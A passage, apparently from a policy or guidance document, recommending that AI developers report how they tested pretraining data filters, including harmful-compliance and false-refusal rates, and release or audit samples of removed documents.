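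- which models they trained to test the filter, what the control was, and the rates of harmful compliance and false refusal in both

If developers did not test whether a filter made the model safer, their documentation should say so, because readers may otherwise take a count of removed documents as proof that it did. Developers should also release a random sample of the removed items, with the reason for each removal. When the items are too dangerous or private to publish, developers could give outside auditors access to the sample and publish the filter error rates the auditors find.
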